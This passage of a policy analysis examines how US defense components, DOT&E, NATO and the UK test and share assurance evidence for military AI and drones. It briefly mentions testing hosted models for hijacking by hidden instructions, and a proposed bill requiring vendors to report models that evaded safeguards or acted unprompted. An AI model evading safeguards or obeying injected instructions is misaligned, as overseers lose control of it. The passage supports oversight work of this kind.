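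To reduce delay, Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires authorizing officials to meet timelines for cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A deadline may encourage an official to use existing evidence, but it could also encourage a quick refusal. The department's preferred process for buying software also calls for maximum sharing and reciprocity, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*.

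The newest order is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction the CIO signed on August 31 that took effect on September 8. It requires the department's software platforms to produce security evidence in standard, machine-readable formats, such as an inventory of each program's software components, a record of how engineers built it, and scan results. Authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity." The wording is firmer than the 2024 memo's, and standard formats remove one legitimate reason for retesting, that officials could not interpret another component's files. Components can still ask the CIO for an exception.

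For AI performance, the instruction instead requires each component to work out the risks of its particular use of each AI-enabled capability, set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterward. The Marine Corps therefore has to accept standard Army evidence that the drone's software is secure, but it must establish for itself that the drone recognizes vehicles well enough for marines. The coast-road calculation supports treating security and performance evidence differently.

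The instruction also requires testers to accept automated test results and data from systems in use if they are realistic enough. It leaves that judgment to testers, so a Marine Corps tester may still decide that flights over dry land are not realistic enough for surf.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, highlighted the requirement that software teams also keep a record of models, versions and significant datasets and include it in the evidence that accompanies the software. This record would supply the first item in the drone's package and part of the second. But the instruction refers to models that teams use "to generate or test software," so it is unclear whether a recognition model inside a drone counts. The instruction also excludes software funded with research and prototyping money until it moves into acquisition or operational use,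 and many drone models begin with that funding.

The Senate may go further. The summary of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 calls for one version of the Risk Management Framework across the services, with consistent rules and a modern shared platform. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own bill.

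### The November counter-drone memo

Counter-drone weapons would be a natural candidate for approvals that carry over, because many bases face similar threats and want the same equipment. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes new guidance on these weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in a memo dated November 5, 2026. The memo requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's coordinating body for such weapons. Components must also send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

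Vincent mentions no rule that would let one component rely on another's approval. If the Army has approved a laser for a desert base, an Air Force base beside a civilian airport apparently still needs its own approval. But the memo pressures the Air Force's reviewers to hurry, which could lead them to use Army evidence where it fits. It could also lead them to use that evidence where it doesn't fit, because a reviewer who asks for a week of tests near the airport must now report that week as a risk.

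The reports could still help with reciprocity. If five bases delay the same laser because nobody has tested it near airliners, the task force will see that they share the same problem and could arrange a single test for all of them.

### Commercial models that every component uses

The case for testing once looks strongest when every component uses the same model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. It then made a generative AI tool, GenAI.mil, available to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It left out Anthropic, with which it has a continuing dispute over limits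 on military use of the company's models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The agreements allow deployment "for lawful operational use," a phrase that covers what the military may do with the models but not what the companies must tell testers.

A central team can test some properties of a hosted model for everyone, such as whether it leaks one user's data to another, whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack it, how often it invents sources, and how a new version compares with the old one on a fixed set of questions. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, already works this way on USAi, a chatbot platform for federal agencies. Its officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. However, officials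 at the government's standards institute told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist, because AI services are so varied and complex.

Other properties depend on the user's task, documents and permissions. Suppose an Air Force maintenance office asks a model to search 10,000 repair reports for signs of a dangerous crack, and the model has the same error rates as the drone detector. If one report in 200 describes a real crack, the model raises about 244 alarms, of which 45 are correct. Inspecting 244 parts to find 45 cracks is probably worthwhile. If a Navy watch team looking for hostile boats got the same results, it could not fire on all 244 boats, because 199 of them would not be hostile. A central test could have produced identical error rates for both users, but only the users know how much harm a mistake would do in their own work.

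How much testing a model needs also depends on its permissions, which the component sets. A model that can send a supply order itself needs more testing than one that only drafts the order for a clerk to check.

Hosted models also change for everyone at once. If 100 military offices had each tested their own use of one model, a vendor's update would put all 100 sets of results in doubt. To avoid the waste of every office starting over, each could give a few hundred of its own test questions to a central team. The team would run the old and new versions of the model on all the questions and alert only the offices whose scores had changed. The questions would have to stay hidden from the vendor, as White House budget office guidance already advises for independent AI tests.

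One service can rely on another's test results only if vendors announce updates and identify versions exactly. Testers also need to know about security breaches, known weaknesses, and incidents in which a model evaded its safeguards, because they cannot discover a theft at the vendor's data center by asking the model questions. Current rules cover part of this. The August instruction requires components to make vendors report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities by a deadline the CIO sets. Companies whose AI tools help write the department's software must also promise not to train outside models on government data or prompts, and allow audits of how people use the tools.

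### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed broader disclosure in October 2026. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent lists what these companies would have to report:

- their security policies and practices;
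- who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to its training;
- suspected incidents, including theft, sabotage and unauthorized access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without a prompt or otherwise behaved in a concerning way.

The companies would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would report serious weaknesses or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of determining that the problem was material.

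The bill would help with the "known failures" in an evidence package, and one report to the Pentagon could replace separate questions from every component. But service testers would benefit only if the Pentagon passed the information on to them instead of leaving it with counterintelligence staff. Because the bill is mainly about security, a company could also comply fully without revealing that its model summarizes naval reports badly. It is unclear which deals would count, because a contract with a $200 million ceiling may lead to much less spending than that.

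Vincent reported on the bill on October 8, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Its sponsors have other legislative options. In an undated interview, Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described working on similar reporting language for the annual defense bill. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors. That month, Gillibrand also introduced a separate bill on secure and accountable military AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee's proposed incident program would have the department track, report and fix AI failures, which might help vendors' warnings reach the services.

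### Lessons that stay with one program

Even without sharing test results, one service can help another avoid a bad contract by sharing what it learned from buying AI. In April 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies did not systematically collect such lessons. GAO had studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them military, and warned that the sample does not represent all federal AI. The evidence from the agencies' policies was clearer, because none of the four required officials to record what they had learned. Officials from all four agencies told GAO that they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own.

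Some of what program managers have learned would be valuable to other services. Managers of Maven learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors to account, so they added performance requirements to later ones. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts. The Army turned down a proposal to license targeting AI for its new infantry combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. A Marine Corps buyer who received a similar offer would want to know about the Army's decision.

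GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a government-wide repository that the General Services Administration manages. The Pentagon agreed. The repository could hold the contract clause that gives the government the right to share the drone's test results, but it would not hold the results themselves because it is for lessons about buying. A program office needs that clause before it signs with the contractor.

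## Whether the center or the services can stay independent and keep pace

A Marine Corps buyer has more reason to trust the Army's test results if someone outside the Army has checked them. The central operational test office, which Congress made independent by law, does this for large programs. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut two-thirds of its authorized civilian posts without changing its legal duties. The office could therefore remain legally independent but have too few people to read the test plans.

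### The 2025 cuts to the central operational test office

Hegseth gave the order in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office that made it harder to field the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Officials had seven days to send layoff notices to the other civilians and end the office's contractor support. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

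GAO audited the changes in the first half of 2026 and listed the authorized civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
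| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The recovery was uneven. The cyber team has almost all its posts back, but the land team, which would presumably review the Army's target-recognition drone, has 5 of its former 19.

Other accounts give different starting totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 staff. According to Military Times, the reorganization abolished a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. GAO's table has no row for that directorate, whose posts may explain part of the difference in totals. If so, the table understates the loss in the area closest to AI.

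The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Without a public count for each cause, outsiders can't tell how many programs left the list because the office lacked time to oversee them. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts the reduction at 99 programs and notes that it included operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

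Even with the shorter list, the office's workload grew from about three listed programs per authorized civilian post (265 ÷ 89) to nearly four (173 ÷ 45). The staff who follow individual programs told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped work on the contract of the nonprofit institute that manages the data.

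The office lost seniority as well as people. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, with standing roughly equal to a two-star general's. Lower-grade staff now do those jobs on top of their own, and a general who runs a weapons program may find them easier to ignore.

Coverage is thinnest for programs designed to move fast. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition," a route for quickly building prototypes and fielding weapons. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, but the law that defines its duties does not mention them. Its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported no confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected fault, but this is only mildly reassuring because the people who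 left were responsible for detecting such faults.

### The department's reasons and Congress's response

Some testing is duplicated. After Army testers evaluate a drone, for example, central staff may evaluate the same evidence again. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E promised to eliminate duplicate work and to use more data from contractors, developmental tests and systems already in service. It also said it was helping to coordinate assessments of kill chains that involve several services. A small office that concentrated on these kill chains and left most single systems to the services could do more for a joint commander than a large one that rechecked every system. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

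Hegseth's broader argument is about speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Soldiers are also in danger when they have no drone because its tests are unfinished. But making this trade requires estimates of both risks, and independent tests are one of the main sources of information about acquisition risk. The expected savings are a weaker reason, since they come to about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defense budget that the department later proposed for 2027.

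The department has also been slow to explain the cuts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 asking for the studies behind them. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO as reporting that by May the Pentagon had given Congress neither a justification nor a required analysis of the effects. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress had ordered the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. The fiscal 2027 budget request nonetheless proposed the further two-thirds cut that the Arms Control Association noted. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that lawmakers consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of the fast programs.

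On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, which has archived them. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection. A defense official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no such controls, and Warren and Norcross want the reports back online. Military testers can presumably still read them, but taxpayers, outside engineers and most journalists have lost the easiest way to check whether a service has fixed a fault.

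### The January 2026 strategy and the power to waive rules

Hegseth made speed the organizing idea of the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," but did not define "imperfect alignment." He told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release and to make this a primary criterion for buying them.

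Thirty days may be enough for an office to check a chatbot with a few hundred stored questions, but it is too short for six weeks of flight trials. The target seems intended for commercial general-purpose models, though the strategy also covers AI for battle management and targeting.

Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification," contracting and hiring. The sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, but he could also have meant obstacles that delay tests, such as a shortage of test ranges. He said "we are blowing up these barriers" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

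The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and may waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board cannot waive the central test director's approval of operational test plans for major programs, because statute requires it. The board could in principle waive at least parts of the 2024 manual on testing AI and the directive on autonomous weapons, because both are department policies. The rules written specifically for AI and autonomy are therefore easier to remove than the older rules for major weapons. The under secretary also supervises the developmental test office and the CDAO, and so oversees both the advice on testing and the board that can set it aside. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

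*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that this turns oversight from a baseline into something officials can negotiate away. It adds that the department is losing the acquisition staff who would need to judge each waiver. Supporters of the board could reply that some rules should be dropped. A requirement written for aircraft may be pointless for software that sorts repair records, and a recorded waiver is better than a program office quietly ignoring the rule.

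The strategy does provide for evidence, mainly from use. Hegseth wanted continuous field experiments, feedback within days, and measures of usage and mission impact that would guide later funding. But usage figures can be misleading. If 10,000 mechanics consult a model every day, its usage figures will look excellent even if it misses one dangerous crack in five. Measuring mission impact would reveal the problem only if someone inspected the parts the model had cleared.

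### A central buyer who also oversees tests

In July 2025, Hegseth left much of the safety approval for drones to the services. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), he told the service secretaries to determine their own airworthiness and release requirements, with exemptions for most drones under about 55 pounds. On June 29, 2026, he moved much of this authority to the center in a Department of War memo directing the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems to set safety certification standards for every program in the portfolio.

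The manager can settle disputes that the services cannot. The portfolio would cover both the Army's drone and the Air Force's counter-drone system, and the manager may enforce joint technical standards for both. One official could therefore decide which service must change its software so that the base stops shooting down silent drones.

The same memo weakens the separation between buyer and tester. The manager directs purchases and budgets, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and oversees its operational testing. Staff from other organizations can come under the manager's direction, and the manager may then contribute to their performance reviews. If those staff include testers, the manager may help evaluate the people who test the drones the manager buys. Component heads must coordinate with the manager before discussing the testing of these systems with Congress. The manager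 has the useful power to halt fielding a system, but doing so would delay the deliveries for which the manager is responsible.

The memo never mentions the central operational test office. It also excludes from the manager's authority current major defense acquisition programs, which the office must review by law. The manager therefore has authority mainly over programs where central independent review is weakest. The office could add more of these programs to its oversight list, but it would have to review them with its remaining staff.

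The Navy's own portfolio manager for robotic systems adds another layer of management. The Department of the Navy said the post would correct years of fragmented buying that had dispersed accountability. It would help to hold testing to the same standard of accountability by stating which of the two managers is responsible for a Navy drone that fails its trials.

### Who would test for the Autonomous Warfare Command

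Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale." Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, aims for an initial capability by October 1, 2027. Each service will also create a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The legislation that the command needs could come through the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill, which would create a robot warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The bill has stalled, but POGO pointed out in September that senators could still negotiate with the House on the basis of the committee's text. The project's leaders have also planned for the possibility that legislation fails. They wrote in a November 30 memo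 obtained by Vincent that without it the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Such delegation could let the command start work before Congress decides who checks its equipment.

Published plans do not name a tester. The command could create its own test unit, staffed by people who fly the drones every week. They would find practical faults quickly, and a commander whose troops depend on a drone has good reason to want honest results. But the same commander would have chosen the drone and promised to deliver it, so the command would have the services' conflict of interest on a larger scale.

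The center could instead ask the service test agencies to run its trials. They have the ranges and aircraft and would not report to the command. However, Army and Navy testers might judge the same drone by different standards, and each would know that its own service had a component in the command.

Central buying and command can make drones compatible, but neither makes their assurance independent. A third arrangement could make it independent by keeping the service testers and having the central operational test office (DOT&E) approve the test plan and report on the result. Special Operations Command is a precedent, since it buys some of its own equipment and DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report still has a section on its programs. Congress could require the same oversight for the new command in the law that creates it. If the secretary builds the command from delegated authorities, Congress will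 have less chance to set that condition.

### What a second reviewer adds

Hegseth used "redundant" to mean wasteful, but engineers use the word for a spare part that keeps a machine working when another part fails. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public agencies need redundancy too, because overlap protects them from the errors of any single office.

Suppose the Army's drone has 100 flaws that matter, and the Army's evaluators miss 20 of them. If a central reviewer also misses 20 percent, and their mistakes are independent, about 4 flaws get past both (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4).

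Reviewers who read the same evidence are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose 10 of the 100 flaws are invisible to both, perhaps because they appear only in fog and nobody flew in fog. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total, so each misses 10 of the 90 visible flaws, or one in nine. Both miss only about 1 of the 90 (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1), which together with the 10 invisible flaws means about 11 get through. The second reviewer now catches 9 of the flaws that the Army missed, where a fully independent one would have caught 16. A few flights in fog would help far more than a third reviewer with the same blind spot, who would catch only about one more flaw.

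The reviewers could not discover the blind spot by comparing their lists. Each list would contain 80 flaws, with about 71 in common. A standard method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake would give a total of about 90 flaws (80 × 80 ÷ 71). Together the reviewers would have found 89 different flaws, so they would conclude that they had missed only one.

Central reviewers will share the Army's blind spot unless they read the test plan early enough to insist on flights in fog. DOT&E's plan to reuse more contractor and developmental data carries a similar risk. It saves range time, but if everyone relies on the contractor's images, they will all miss whatever those images leave out. The office can reduce this risk by reusing data for familiar conditions and reserving its own tests for conditions the developer did not choose.

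If an overworked central reviewer misses 60 percent of all flaws, including the same 10 invisible ones, about 16 flaws get past both reviewers, compared with 20 past the Army alone. By this estimate, the cuts would reduce the value of central review without eliminating it.

### When extra reviewers make people careless

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security that adding safeguards can make an organization less safe. An extra guard at a nuclear site could be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

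All three problems could occur in testing. A second office can leak the withheld test images to a contractor. Army testers may skip testing in fog because they expect the central office to ask about it, while the central office assumes the Army knows which weather conditions to test. An Army official may then field a doubtful drone more readily because two offices have passed it. Shared duties failed over Iraq in 1994, when several people on an AWACS crew could have told the fighter pilots about the helicopters and none did.

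Reviewers would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit. In the example with 10 invisible flaws, each reviewer's miss rate would have to double, from 20 to 40 percent, before two reviewers let through as many flaws as one careful reviewer. No one seems to have published measurements of whether military testers relax this much when they know someone else will check.

Defenders of a second review can also change how it works. The Army's evaluators could certify that the results are accurate, and the central office could certify that the tests covered the right conditions, so that neither could assume the other had done its job. Each could write down its findings before seeing the other's. A trusted third party could plant known errors in the test data and count how many each office found, which would measure carelessness directly. The Army official who accepts the risk should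 remain personally accountable, however many offices have agreed. These measures would do little to prevent a leak, and giving fewer people the images would work better.

### How each arrangement fails

Suppose any reviewing body has a 10 percent chance of being too weak or too compromised to do its job in a given year. With one central body, the chance that no service's systems are properly reviewed that year is 10 percent. With five independent service bodies, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 41 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The average amount of bad reviewing is the same under both arrangements, but central failures are rarer and affect every service at once.

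In practice the services are less independent than this, because they all answer to the same secretary and the January strategy applied to all of them at once. Warren and Norcross's letter also referred to the services reducing their own testing capacity. If those reductions continue, the center and the services could be weak at the same time.

| Arrangement | Likely failure | Who is exposed | What outsiders could notice |
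|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central reviewer | Leaders cut its staff, money or access to data | Every service | Fewer posts, listed programs and published reports |
| Central buyer who oversees testing | Pressure to deliver shapes the tests | Users of every system in the portfolio | Very little, unless another office reviews the tests |
| Each service assures its own systems | Testers come to favor their service's programs | That service, and others that use its systems | Results of outside audits, or failures in joint operations |
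| Common methods with separate testing | Services share an error in a tool, or choose easy conditions for it | Every user of the tool, or one service | Gaps between simulated and real results |

The failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. GAO could measure the damage to the central office by counting posts and programs, but a service whose testers have grown too sympathetic to its programs may still be fully staffed and complete all its reports. In the 1980s Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, and in 1986 Congress gave the central office responsibility for live-fire testing. Cutting that office therefore also makes bad testing by a service harder to detect, since the office is one of the bodies best placed to notice it.

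### Keeping up with monthly updates

Neither the center nor the services can fully test every new version of a frequently retrained model. If a quarter of the 173 listed programs contained a model that changed every month, the central office would have about 520 updates a year to test, or roughly one a month for each of its 45 civilian posts, on top of its other work.

The services have many more testers, but they have their own causes of delay. Warren and Norcross wrote that by August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had acted on none of the 13 recommendations that GAO made in December 2025, including those on earlier and repeated testing. Testing that starts when a drone is nearly finished will slow the program down whether the testers work for the Army or for the secretary.

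In a practical division of work, the services would run automated tests on every update, and the central office would approve the rules for those tests and recheck a random sample. If it rechecked 10 percent of the 520 updates, it would examine about one a week. A program office that released a faulty update every month would then have a 72 percent chance of having at least one selected within a year (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>). If reviewers missed a fifth of the faulty updates they examined, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 63 percent. Many of these checks would come after troops had begun using the update, so sampling would be better at discouraging careless releases than at stopping any particular one.

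## Assurance among NATO allies

In the United States, the defense secretary can order the Army or the Air Force to change its software. Nobody in NATO can give Poland or Germany such an order. The alliance has 32 members, decides by consensus and depends on forces that its members own. Each nation buys its own weapons and approves them under its own law. It can also refuse to share test data, which may be secret, belong to a contractor or fall under export controls. German officials decide whether a German drone is fit to field, even if a NATO commander leads the unit that uses it in an operation.

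NATO owns some systems itself, including a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft and five RQ-4D surveillance drones based in Sicily. In March 2025, its communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the American command software, for NATO's operational headquarters. A NATO body can set requirements for these systems and demand evidence from the supplier. However, NATO relied on Italy's military airworthiness authority to certify the RQ-4D.

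NATO's rules on AI place duties on NATO's own bodies, which the alliance calls the NATO Enterprise, and give nations advice.

### Six principles and a review board

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the Pentagon's five, with lawfulness added as a principle of its own. On reliability, NATO calls for testing throughout a system's life, "including through established NATO and/or national certification procedures." Because of the "and/or", Canada and Italy can each satisfy the principle with national tests that have little in common.

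*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the principles as soft norms, meant partly to persuade private companies that NATO is an ethical customer. The principles could achieve this without changing how anyone tests drones.

Defense ministers agreed to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, and NATO announced that the board's first task would be a certification standard. Each nation nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Under the board's published terms, leaders of NATO's own AI projects "will periodically complete self-assessments" against the principles, and NATO bodies will have to comply with the certification standard "once issued." But nations "may choose" to use the board's toolkits and recommended practices.

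The official in charge of NATO's version of Maven should therefore assess it against the six principles, but the US Army does not have to show the board anything about its own use of Maven. The NATO assessment also has a familiar weakness, because the people who run a project assess it themselves. The board's listed functions do not include rejecting a project or inspecting a nation's weapon. Under its terms, the board should also avoid raising unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption.

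### The certification standard that has not appeared

The board began work on the standard on February 7, 2023. NATO (2023) said the standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances" and that the board would finish it by the end of the year. On November 28, David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, still expected to meet that deadline, according to C4ISRNet.

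Later documents suggest a long delay. A NATO staff briefing from May 2024, Nguyen's *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, lists standards among the board's functions but does not mention a finished one. That November, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) described the board as still developing it. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on November 9, has a detailed timeline that includes the start of the work but not its completion. There appears to be no public record that NATO has issued the standard, almost three years after it was due. NATO could have issued it internally, in which case outsiders cannot know what it requires or who uses it.

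The board's terms describe the planned standard as a "process standard," which means it would examine how a team develops and manages its AI. Suppose a Dutch team and a Spanish team both document their data, name an accountable official, test for bias and plan for monitoring. Both could earn the certificate even if the Dutch drone finds 95 percent of armored vehicles and the Spanish one finds 70 percent. A commander who took the certificate as a measure of the drones' performance would be badly misled, though it would still give the commander some reason to believe the two figures.

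NATO has had more success with a toolkit. In late 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's responsible AI chief, said his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its toolkit matched to the alliance's principles. He told Breaking Defense that this version was not public, and NATO does not seem to have released it since. Johnson hoped that aligned processes would eventually let allies accept a model that another ally had certified, in which case "we may not have to run it through our process."

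That hope depends on the processes staying aligned. The Pentagon's 2026 redefinition of responsible AI has no obvious counterpart in NATO's six principles. Tradewind AI, the Pentagon's AI contracting site, now offers an "AI Assurance Toolkit" with a description much like the old toolkit's. An ally can't easily check whether the NATO version reflects either change.

### What a standardization agreement settles

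NATO has decades of experience getting nations to adopt common technical rules. Its main instrument is the standardization agreement, or STANAG, in which nations agree to implement a standard. A nation or NATO body proposes an agreement, and a committee of national representatives decides whether the alliance needs it. National experts then write the draft. Each nation may ratify it, ratify it with reservations, decline to ratify it or stay out. Once enough nations have ratified, the NATO Standardization Office publishes the agreement. Each nation then carries it out through its own orders, contracts and equipment, on its own schedule.

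Reservations reduce the value of an agreement faster than they reduce the number of participating nations. NATO's 32 members form 496 pairs (32 × 31 ÷ 2). If 20 ratify a standard and 5 of those refuse to implement its section on emergency commands, only 15 nations share that section. They form 105 pairs, or 21 percent of the total.

Even when fully adopted, a standard settles only what it covers. STANAG 4586 defines the interfaces between drones and the stations that control them. It describes five levels of interoperability, from receiving a drone's data indirectly to controlling its whole flight, including launch and recovery. At the third level, a Latvian operator could steer the camera on a British drone, then on a Polish one.

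Suppose both drones conform to the standard and carry software that recognizes armored vehicles. Along a road with 1,000 farm vehicles, the British software mistakes 10 for armored vehicles and the Polish software mistakes 80. Both drones still respond to commands and send back pictures. A conformance test cannot distinguish them because the standard sets no accuracy requirement for the software.

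A STANAG can contain performance and safety requirements. STANAG 4671, for example, is an airworthiness code for larger fixed-wing drones that covers structure, engines and control systems. The engineers who wrote it could adapt existing codes for crewed aircraft. Nobody has a comparable code for a learned vehicle detector. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defense, notes that existing safety certification assumes deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and does not accommodate the ways AI fails.

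### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, JSP 936, is one of the more detailed national rules. It applies to nearly every defense project that uses AI, from early research to disposal, including target recognition, planning software and language models for personnel work. It does not cover ordinary search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk. Its scope is wider than that of the Pentagon's 2024 test manual, which excludes generative AI for now.

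Who can approve a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The service or other organization running the project can approve "minor" or "moderate" risks. "Major" risks go to a defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. "Severe" and "critical" risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A central AI policy unit gives special attention to weapons and to especially novel or contentious uses.

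Britain centralizes a decision based on how dangerous the system is, while the United States mostly goes by a program's size, its place on an oversight list or its type of weapon. A decision about a cheap but dangerous drone could therefore go to a minister in Britain, but might stay within the Army in the United States.

However, the rating measures the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates its drone "severe" without safeguards and "moderate" with a soldier who confirms every label. The project then stays inside the service because of a safeguard that the team may not have tested yet. Soldiers can also reject real targets, as in the US Army drone example, so a British reviewer would do well to ask for trial results before accepting the lower rating.

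The directive requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. Teams must show that the AI works throughout its intended operating conditions, including at their edges, and that it behaves safely when given inputs from outside them. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose old abilities while learning new ones. They must also analyze any difference between the test system and the one that troops will use. The directive sets no universal pass mark, and in some cases it allows a team to argue that the AI is at least as good as the person or system it replaces.

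Each major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the same senior civil servant. All of them had named an officer by the time the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The Pentagon has nothing quite like the annual statement. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the American pathway for buying software has no fixed check, before a program moves from planning to execution, that human oversight is technically possible.

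The British rules are harder to evaluate. The ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Projects that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive's second part, which contains the ethical risk assessment that determines who approves a project, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarizes a June 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to decide when evidence is adequate. They reviewed the directive's text and did not measure its results. The ministry has since given suppliers more practical help. The law firm Burges Salmon describes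 guidance that calls for evidence from them about the whole system as well as scores for the model.

### Borrowing an ally's drone

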